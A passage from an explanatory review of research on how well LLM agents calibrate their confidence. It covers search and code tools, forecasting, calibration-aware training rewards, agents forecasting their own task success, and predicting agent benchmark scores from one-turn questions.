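| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7, 5.8, 19.8 | 0.968, 0.904, 0.879 | 81, 85, 68 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4, 48.6, 77.0 | 0.971, 0.913, 0.890 | 34, 43, 12 |

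Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code execution made it less confident in them. Both the increase and the decrease were statistically significant when trained tool use was compared with direct answers. Xuan and colleagues conclude that search causes severe overconfidence and that code execution can reduce overconfidence.

This measure uses the same questions in every setting, so a change in confidence can't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong. But it leaves out every right answer, so it can't show whether calibration improved overall. The last column estimates overall calibration by assuming that the model was about as confident on its other answers. That assumption seems reasonable, because for the trained agents the estimate is within about three points of the ECE that the researchers report elsewhere in the paper.

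The overall results are less consistent. On Natural Questions, trained search seems to have reduced overconfidence by about 20 points, because accuracy rose far more than confidence. On HotpotQA, overconfidence hardly changed. Prompted code use seems to have increased overconfidence on all three mathematics tests because accuracy fell further than confidence, even though the model became less sure of its wrong answers. On AIME 2024, for example, accuracy dropped from 12.2% to 4.4%. Only trained code use improved both measures on every test.

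The experiment also can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject. Search was available only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, where the model's confidence in its wrong answers started at about 97% and had little room to rise. A cleaner test would offer both tools on the same questions. Each edition of AIME has only 30 problems. The pilot also covers only one small model, so its results may not apply to leading models.

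### Why search might inflate confidence

Xuan and colleagues divide tools into two kinds. Evidence tools, such as search engines and document databases, return information that may be irrelevant or wrong. Verification tools, such as code interpreters and calculators, return a definite result. They suggest the difference lies in how the tools fail. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, even when none of it answers the question. An agent may then treat the presence of results, or words in them that match the question, as support for its answer. It may also become more confident just because it has searched.

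This is plausible, but the pilot did not test it. For example, it did not check whether confidence fell after an error message. A program can also run successfully and still give a wrong answer. In the Sputnik example, the agent's program ran with no errors but used the wrong launch date, and a second web page revealed the mistake. Whether a tool verifies an answer therefore depends on what could be wrong with the answer.

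*Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, a forecasting study by Karkar and Chopra (2025), includes examples of search results that misled models without any sign of an error. In one, a model had to predict whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. It correctly predicted that they would when it had no news articles, but switched to the wrong answer when its prompt included search results that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. In another, a model was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines about a likely increase, it wrongly predicted with 65% confidence that they would.

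### Calibration on hard web searches

BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of 1,266 questions, provided early evidence that browsing agents are overconfident. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) built a similar set of 289 questions about the Chinese web, *BrowseComp-ZH*. They report that search increases calibration error and that BrowseComp had shown the same trend.

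The researchers' main example is DeepSeek-R1. Without search, it answered 23.2% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 59%. With search, in DeepSeek's own chat product, it answered 7.6% correctly and had an error of 65%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 82% without search and 73% with it. On this estimate, search made R1 less confident, and its calibration got worse only because its accuracy fell even more. The researchers suspect that unreliable search results overrode the model's internal knowledge. The product also searched only once per question, although the questions were designed to need several searches.

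Other results in the same study don't fit a general rule that search harms calibration. DeepSeek-V3 had a calibration error of 72% without search, while the standard mode of DeepSeek's product, which was probably running the same model, had an error of 66% with search. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches many times, had the highest accuracy (42.9%) and the lowest calibration error (9%) of the 24 systems. The nine systems with search had an average error of 49%, compared with 67% for the 15 without, though the two groups mostly used different models.

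ByteDance's Doubao fits the theory better. Its accuracy rose from 18.7% in standard mode to 26.0% in deep-search mode, but its calibration error also rose, from 37% to 61%. By the same estimate, its confidence rose by about 31 points while its accuracy rose by 7. Part of the increase in confidence could come from the grading instructions, which counted an answer without a stated confidence as 100% confident.

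*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a better-controlled comparison. It uses 830 of the BrowseComp questions and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each model was tested with both a traditional search engine that matches keywords and a stronger one that matches meaning. Because search was available in both conditions, the results show how better search affects calibration, not how adding search affects it.

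| Model | Accuracy, weak search to strong search (%) | Calibration error, weak search to strong search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 to 35.4 | 69.0 to 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 to 36.8 | 29.8 to 24.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 to 36.1 | 22.0 to 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 to 33.0 | 29.3 to 21.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 to 70.1 | 13.5 to 9.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 to 63.5 | 12.6 to 16.8 |

Five of these six models became better calibrated. For the first four, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points and calibration error fell by only 5 to 14, which suggests that their confidence also rose, but by less than their accuracy. The error for o3 increased. Because calibration error has no sign, this may mean that o3 became more overconfident or that it became underconfident, like the model in the opening example.

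Newer models still have large calibration errors when they browse. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *K-BROWSECOMP*, tested agents on 300 questions about Korea with at most ten searches each. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 46%, and had a calibration error of 32%. GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all got about 30% right, but their calibration errors were 38%, 27% and 18%, so the differences must come from how they assigned confidence. The study has no condition without search, so it can't show whether browsing caused the errors.

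An agent's confidence can help rank its answers even when the percentages are far too high. *BrowseConf* (2025) asked two browsing agents for their confidence on BrowseComp. At 90% to 94% confidence, the better agent was right only 53% of the time. Below 70% confidence, accuracy was close to zero, while above 95% it was more than double the overall average. An agent could use this ranking to decide when to try again.

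### Forecasting with and without search

Most comparisons of newer models with and without search come from forecasting. Researchers ask a model about an event that has already happened but its training data doesn't cover, and limit its search to material from before a chosen date. The model gives a probability for each outcome, and the researchers score these probabilities immediately.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Without tools, each model made its forecast in a single response. With tools, it could search a news archive, read articles and run code. Tools improved both the Brier score and accuracy (the share of events where the model's favoured outcome occurred) for all 12 models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the Brier score fell from 0.650 to 0.554, and accuracy rose from 47% to 56%. These Brier scores sum the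 squared errors over all possible outcomes, so they are higher than ordinary Brier scores.

The study doesn't report ECE, and a better Brier score could come entirely from knowing more, but some of the results give indirect evidence about confidence. Spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes would score 0.771. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b had a worse score of 0.896, even though its favoured outcome occurred 32% of the time, compared with 23% for a random choice. Since it chose outcomes better than chance but still scored worse than an even spread, its probabilities were probably too extreme. With tools, its score improved to 0.699. But about a fifth of its forecasts with tools were unusable, and the researchers replaced these with an even spread, which may have helped its score.

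Search can also make forecasts worse. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) had ten models forecast 150 events at five dates each, with and without web search. Search improved every model's overall Brier score, but it made the score worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. It helped all ten models on economic and sports questions and harmed seven of them on politics. GPT-5.2's Brier score on politics was about the same as the market's without search and 48% worse with it. Each category had only 30 events, and the study gives no confidence intervals, so some of these worse scores may be due to chance.

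Search quality also matters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.116 without search and 0.085 when the model directed its own searches. With the weakest search method, the system did no better than without search.

Two studies report calibration error directly, and in both it often got worse. Karkar and Chopra gave four models up to ten news snippets per question instead of a search tool. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and question category. It rose for all four models in entertainment, geopolitics and technology, and fell for all four in finance. GPT-5's ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.16 in geopolitics and fell from 0.20 to 0.14 in finance. Each category had only 25 questions, which is too few for a reliable ECE. The models also all answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

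*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 forecasting questions, only 15% of which resolved "yes". Giving the model news articles helped it slightly to tell likely events from unlikely ones (AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.722), but it also raised the model's average forecast from 33% to 49% and its ECE from 0.183 to 0.343. The more articles the model received, the more likely it thought the event was, as if coverage of a possible event were evidence that it would happen. A prompt stressing how rarely such events occur, together with stricter filtering of the articles, reduced the ECE to 0.242. Always answering 15% would still have had a better Brier score than any version of the system.

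These results may look worse than those from *Forecast-Dojo* because they come from a small model that reads whatever it receives, rather than a frontier agent that chooses its own searches. Together, the studies suggest that good search usually improves strong models' forecasts, but that search can raise confidence without improving the answers much when either the search or the model reading the results is weak.

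### Training agents to express doubt

If an agent's confidence is wrong because of what it learned from its tools, training with the tools might correct it. Xuan and colleagues first tried the combined reward described earlier, which gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. This reward improved calibration but reduced accuracy. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter search agent's ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.09, and its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%.

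On hard questions, that reward gives the agent little reason to try. An honest attempt with a 10% chance of success earns at most 0.01 on average, while a hopeless answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The researchers therefore designed a reward that keeps right and wrong answers apart:

reward if right = 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − c)²]

reward if wrong = −β₂ × c²

Here c is again the agent's confidence, and the constants β₁ and β₂ set how much it matters. A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong answer never earns more than 0. If both constants equal β and the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward works out as

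q + βq² − β(c − q)²

The agent still does best by stating its true chance of success, q, but its expected reward now also includes q. With β = 1, raising the chance of success from zero to 10% increases the expected reward by 0.11 instead of 0.01.

With this reward, the same agent got 45.5% of Natural Questions right, slightly more than before, and its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.30. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions that the agent had not trained on, its ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.58. The reward also raised the agent's AUROC on that set from 0.70 to 0.76. It improved calibration with code execution as well, although the ECE on AIME 2024 fell only from 0.69 to 0.57. Xuan and colleagues tested models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well the method works on larger ones.

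The training used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for search, but the better calibration carried over to live web search. The 3-billion-parameter agent answered 37% of SimpleQA Verified correctly with the Wikipedia copy and 76% with live search. A confidence level that matches the agent's accuracy with one search engine can therefore be about 40 points off with another, even if the model, questions and type of tool are the same.

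*DualStake* (2026) trains the confidence an agent reports after each search as well as after its final answer. Higher confidence increases both the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. This could help an agent learn which search results should change its confidence, since a single score at the end doesn't show where its confidence went wrong.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used a Brier reward to train a forecasting agent, based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that ran its own searches during training. The agent's ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any of the four frontier models tested, and it made fewer searches. However, a separate training run without search reduced ECE from 0.170 to 0.103, so practice with search may not have caused the improvement. Despite their good calibration, the forecasts were not very informative. The trained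 agent's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

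## Can agents predict whether they will finish a whole task?

Before giving an agent a long task, a user would like to know how likely it is to finish. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models' forecasts of their own success in three settings: single programming problems, a series of paid contracts, and software repairs that take dozens of tool calls.

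### Forecasting a single attempt

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. Each model read a task and, without solving it, gave the percentage chance that it would solve it in one attempt, then attempted the task separately. To encourage careful estimates, the researchers warned in the prompt that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the whole problem there and then report the result.

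Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate. Most still ranked tasks better than chance, giving somewhat higher estimates to those they went on to solve. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and the ranking, measured by AUROC, appeared to improve, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models ranked tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models did.

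### Turning down work

In the second experiment, each model received nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and either accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether the program passed. The whole history stayed in its context.

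The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine tasks, each either solvable or unsolvable, so each contract had a 50% chance of being solvable. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became only somewhat less confident but much more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract. Its profit rose even though its AUROC did not.

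An overconfident model whose ranking of tasks is already useful can earn more by accepting fewer of them. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance of success on half of the contracts and can solve 70% of these, and predicts a 70% chance on the other half and can solve 30% of those. If it accepts anything above 50%, it accepts every contract and earns nothing on average. If it requires 80%, it accepts only the better half and earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = $0.40 on each, or $0.20 per contract offered.

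The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also raised their profits substantially, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. No model lost its overconfidence completely. Average estimates stayed above 50% even though half of the contracts were unsolvable and the prompt told the models that an earlier failure on an accepted contract meant they had been overconfident.

Barkan and colleagues argue that the models' decisions were approximately rational and that the fault lay in the estimates. For each model and each running total of profit, they found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. A threshold also shows how strongly a model avoids losses. If w is its current profit, u measures how much it values a given profit, and p is the threshold, then at the threshold it values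 accepting and declining equally:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 70%. If its utility from gaining $1 is 1, its utility from losing $1 must be −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which helps explain why a small drop in confidence could cause a large drop in the number of contracts accepted.

The evidence for rationality is weaker than the close fit suggests. Each model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same line, so the decision may have followed from the number before it. A fitted threshold also predicts decisions well for any model that accepts almost everything. The experiment does show that a stated percentage and a choice usually agree when a model gives them together.

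### Forecasts during the work

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked as agents on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per repair. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually resolving the issue, and it estimated again after submitting.

Most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents got to know each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so during the work. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The final estimate had a significantly higher AUROC than the first for only four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off.

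For the Sonnet models, the AUROC rose over the first few calls and then fell below where it had started. These agents quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve. Their confidence rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, but it kept rising until it caught up. Several of them were much better at telling solved tasks from failed ones when asked to reflect after submission. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

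The first and third experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of agent work on calibration. BigCodeBench tasks require a short program written from a complete description, while SWE-bench Verified tasks require a repair to existing code. Reasoning was off for every model in the first experiment and on for some in the third. Only the third experiment's prompts told the agents that the researchers were judging the accuracy of their estimates. Even the earliest estimate in the third experiment came after one tool call. For a clean comparison, researchers would ask a model for estimates on the same tasks twice, once for a single attempt without tools and once for a full agent run.

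Kaddour and colleagues tested forecasts on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a repair changes 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model made the forecasts. Before the work, this forecaster could read the code and its history but could not change or run anything. During the work, it read the record of the run so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch without seeing test results. None of these estimates is a one-turn measurement, because the forecaster could search the files even before the work began.

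Each cell below gives the mean estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the way through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
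| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The agents' confidence fell as they worked, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". This reduced overconfidence, but the drops did little to predict which runs would fail. Claude's estimates dropped more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). Gemini is a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

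Claude's forecasts also depended heavily on what it saw. Three quarters of the way through a task, its mean estimate was 17%, 10 points below its real success rate. Once the patch was complete, its mean estimate was 61%. Claude seems to have responded more to whether the work looked finished than to whether it was right.

These falling estimates contrast with the rising ones from the Sonnet models. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to read the record and look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell from these studies which difference reversed the trend. In both studies, seeing more of a coding run did not clearly improve the ranking for most models.

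Web research gives a different result. In *Last Step Matters*, five open-weight models used search to answer questions from BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and HLE, and stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through a run, the average AUROC of stated confidence was no higher than 0.60. It was still below 0.70 at 90% of the run, then rose to 0.85 at the final step.

The researchers attribute the late jump to agents changing direction. In one run, the question was about a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, then for both together. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% before the combined search found the right person. The early estimates applied to searches that the agent later dropped. Agents changed direction in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average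 of 8.5 changes per run. Before the last change, confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome, and afterwards the relationship steadily strengthened. The pattern also held among questions of similar difficulty.

### Judging finished work

A final AUROC of 0.85 for web research is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for ordinary reviews of finished patches. One likely reason is that BrowseComp answers are easy to check. An agent has good evidence of success if it has found a person who meets every condition, and good evidence of failure if it has run out of searches. A software patch can look complete whether or not it works. The results for HLE fit this explanation, since its answers are harder to check against a web page and final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.79 across the five models, compared with 0.89 on BrowseComp.

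The setups also differ. In the web research study, the agent that did the work gave the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer received only the task and the patched code, so it had no record of failed commands or abandoned ideas.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch can distract a forecaster from the difficulty of the task. One task required support for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the setting's exact name. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave 82%, but the patch failed. For all three models, the AUROC was higher before the work than after it, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT was 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after, and Gemini succeeded on only 22 tasks.

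Telling the reviewer to search for bugs made it less overconfident. On a task about search fields in a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer gave a patch that added one line an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the patch, which did fail, a 25% chance. Across all the tasks, the bug-finding prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

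GPT's ECE fell because it marked everything down, not because it found real faults. Its confidence dropped by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that failed. Kaddour and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which adjusts each estimate with an S-shaped curve that has two fitted numbers. This reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, but the curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so it didn't help tell good patches from bad ones. Because the AUROC was only 0.58, a well-fitted curve puts most estimates close to GPT's average success rate of 35%. The adjusted estimates are calibrated but, much like those of the flat model in the first section, give little information about which patches work.

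The bug-finding prompt may also have helped Gemini and Claude distinguish failed patches from successful ones. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, but neither model's difference between failed and successful patches was statistically significant. Even with this prompt, all three models had Brier scores worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

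Kaddour and colleagues also used 25 tasks to check whether models favour their own work. Both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Since GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks, both reviewers may have noticed a real difference in quality while greatly overrating both models' patches.

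Rabanser and colleagues examined how this kind of self-assessment has changed across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of the 165 GAIA questions and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. After finishing, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 with the full record of its work in view. They prompted it to consider any errors it had met and whether it had completed every step.

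Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was even consistently underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, all the models were still severely overconfident, though the newer Claude models improved modestly. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and some of the most recent models were worse than their predecessors. The improvement on τ-bench started from a low level. For most models, accepting only the agent's most confident results would have been no better than accepting a random selection, with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 as modest exceptions.

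Some of the apparent overconfidence in older results came from faulty grading. Rabanser and colleagues removed 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them, and calibration improved markedly. If one task in five has a wrong reference result, an agent that is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence, but is always marked as failing those tasks, passes only 72% of all tasks and looks 18 points overconfident solely because of the grading.

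Studies usually find that agents are overconfident when they judge whole tasks, but not always. Two of the studies examined whether hidden reasoning helps. Barkan and colleagues found no benefit, and Rabanser and colleagues found no significant improvement on GAIA. Results differ most on ranking, with the AUROC of confidence in finished work ranging from close to chance for code reviews to 0.85 for web research.

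### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Even an AUROC of 0.85 doesn't show whether the agent is recognising that a task is hard or that this particular attempt is going badly. Hathidara separates these abilities from a third influence, how far the run has progressed.

Suppose an agent attempts an easy task ten times and succeeds nine times, then attempts a hard task ten times and succeeds once. It states 80% confidence on every attempt at the easy task and 20% on every attempt at the hard one. Of the 100 ways to pair a successful attempt with a failed one, 81 pair a success on the easy task with a failure on the hard one, so the success has the higher confidence. Another 18 pair attempts at the same task, which have equal confidence. In the last pair, the failure has the higher confidence. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though the agent cannot tell which attempts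 at the same task will succeed. Comparing only attempts at the same task gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Counting every step as a separate forecast can also inflate the AUROC, because confidence may change as a run progresses. Suppose successful runs end after 5 steps, failed runs continue to a limit of 20, and confidence starts at the same level in every run and drops by one point per step. All steps after the fifth then come from failed runs. A randomly chosen step from a successful run has higher confidence than one from a failed run 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half, even though confidence depends only on the step number.

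Hathidara measured these effects with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At every step, the agent stated its chance of eventually succeeding. The training rewarded confidence that matched the final outcome, and the last column below gives the range over four versions of it. The last row replaces confidence with the step number, ranking earlier steps higher.

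| AUROC compares | Untrained, all steps | Untrained, first three steps | Trained, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from any task | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Tasks, by their average confidence | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Steps from any task, using only the step number | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Across all steps, the step number predicted success better than the agent's confidence. The step number had no predictive value in the first three steps, so Hathidara relies mainly on those. In those steps, the untrained agent was already fairly good at recognising hard tasks but only slightly better than chance at recognising failing attempts. When Hathidara used steps from the whole run and compared attempts at the same task and step, the agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.63.

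Training helped the agent recognise hard tasks earlier. The AUROC of its first estimate, given before the game had responded to any action, rose from 0.56 before training to between 0.64 and 0.70 after. In a separate check with randomness turned off, the untrained agent's first estimate was 50% on every task. Training did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task in ALFWorld, and no version met the criterion that Hathidara had set in advance. That test was weak because few tasks had both a success and a failure before and after training.

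In TextWorld, a second text game, the change in this ability was statistically significant over the first three steps. But the AUROC for attempts at the same task rose only from about 0.48 to 0.51, still no better than chance. An agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format reached 0.52.

Over all steps in ALFWorld, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 after training, while mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs, so much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, about what they would have scored by stating the average success rate at every step. In the first three steps, where the success rate was about 20%, they did slightly better than such a constant forecast.

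The AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.85 on recorded runs, mentioned in the first section, also partly reflect how far along the run was. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed what those two quantities could predict, trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while untrained confidence was near chance.

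Kaddour and colleagues ran each model once per task, so their AUROCs can't separate a task's difficulty from the quality of an attempt. A forecast made before the work starts can reflect only the task's difficulty. A later forecast could also reflect the quality of the particular attempt, but the coding results give little sign that it does.

### Predicting success from the record of a run

Agents' stated confidence is not the only source of a forecast. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* trains a small separate model on the token probabilities from a whole run. It condenses them into 48 measurements, such as how much confidence varies within a step, how it changes between steps, and how it looks at the first and last steps. The forecast is then

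C = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of measurements, w gives each one a weight, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers fit the weights to runs with known outcomes. A penalty on the weights removes measurements that add little, which matters because they may have only a few hundred runs to learn from.

The table compares this method with the agent's stated confidence on factual questions (SimpleQA), postgraduate science questions (GPQA) and HLE, all answered by agents with tools.

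| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, fitted | AUROC, stated | AUROC, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Unlike the agent, the fitted model learned from outcomes on the same test. This advantage matters most on HLE, where ECE almost disappeared but AUROC hardly moved. As with Platt scaling of GPT's code reviews, most of the gain came from learning how often the agent succeeds. Temperature scaling also learns from outcomes, but it only reduced the ECE of final-step token probabilities on HLE from 0.69 to 0.44. This is probably because it can pull a high probability towards 50% but not below it, which is not enough for an agent that usually fails.

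When the fitted model is applied to a new test, it can rank runs as well as a model trained on that test but give percentages suited to the old one. When the researchers trained it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to HLE, its AUROC was 0.645, the same as for a model trained on HLE, but its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031. Transfer worked much better between similar tests. When trained on SimpleQA and applied to HotpotQA, the model had an ECE of 0.070, slightly lower than one trained on HotpotQA. A version trained on seven tests had a lower ECE on GAIA than a version trained on GAIA (0.118 versus 0.142), but ranked the runs less well.

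The method needs a finished run and the probability of every token, which many commercial services don't provide. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) avoids the need for token probabilities by basing the forecast on a stored bank of past experience. On AppWorld, where failed runs often look clean, this raised the average AUROC over four models from 0.72 for stated confidence to 0.86. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored between 0.775 and 0.846, ahead of a trained checker that examined features of the patch, such as its size. The experience-based method ignores the number of steps in a run because step counts can predict failure for spurious reasons. It also ranks runs better as the bank grows, so an agent starting on an unfamiliar kind of work would benefit less.

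## Do one-turn scores predict which model makes the better agent?

Agent evaluations are expensive. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified at $1.19 per task, or about $595 for all 500 tasks. A question on most one-turn tests costs less than two cents. If scores on these tests could predict which model is the better agent, a developer comparing many models would need far fewer full runs. *PACE* also provides the strongest evidence that they can.

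### Predicting agent scores from 100 questions

Song and colleagues used 14 recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model's scores on four agent benchmarks, all run with the OpenHands scaffold: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (fixing bugs whose reports include images) and SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a bug). They also had the models' results on about 44,000 questions from 19 non-agent benchmarks, which cover areas such as science, mathematics, planning and following instructions.

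The method, PACE, picks 100 of these questions for each agent benchmark. It measures a question's relevance, which is the rank correlation between the models' results on that question and their agent scores. PACE ignores whether this correlation is positive or negative, so a question that the better agents tend to get wrong counts as much as one they tend to get right. It also uses singular value decomposition to measure how much each question contributes to the main patterns in the table of results. One list contains the questions with the highest relevance, and another contains those with the highest product of the two measures.

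For each list, a linear regression then gives every question a weight:

predicted agent score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the model's result on the first question, w₁ is that question's weight, and so on. The regression sets the weights to minimise the squared error on models with known agent scores. The final prediction is a weighted average of the predictions from the two lists.

With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agent scores by luck. Song and colleagues therefore left out each of the 14 models in turn, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. Their results for lasso, a standard regression method that selects questions and sets weights in one step, show why this precaution matters. Lasso's average error was only 0.5 points on the models used to fit it, but 5.7 points on the models left out.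 PACE's average error was 2.9 points on the models used to fit it and 3.8 points on those left out.

The table gives PACE's results for the models left out. The last column comes from a separate regression that predicted which of two models would score higher.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83 |
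| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85 |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90 |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84 |

PACE's predictions had the smallest error on SWE-bench Verified but ranked the models least accurately there, probably because the models' real scores were close together. If predictions have a Pearson correlation of r with the real scores, their root-mean-square error is at least √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of those scores. On SWE-bench Verified, r was 0.61, so the error was at least 79% of the standard deviation. Predicting the average score for every model would give an error equal to the standard deviation, so PACE improved on that forecast by at most 21%.

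The 84% figure also includes many easy pairs. If the errors on two models are independent and roughly normal, an average error of 3.8 points means their predicted scores must differ by about nine points for the predicted order to have a 90% chance of being right. A developer choosing between two close competitors would still have to run the agents.

The chosen questions don't always resemble the agent's work. For SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks contain only text and code, 63 of the 100 questions were visual puzzles or questions about screenshots of web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the leading models best, while most of the models could already solve the coding questions. Some of the 14 models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, work only with text, so the visual questions may partly measure whether a model can process images at all. Either way, they predict coding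 performance without measuring coding, so a developer could raise a model's predicted score by training it on visual puzzles, even if it got no better at repairing software.

### Weaker results from other studies

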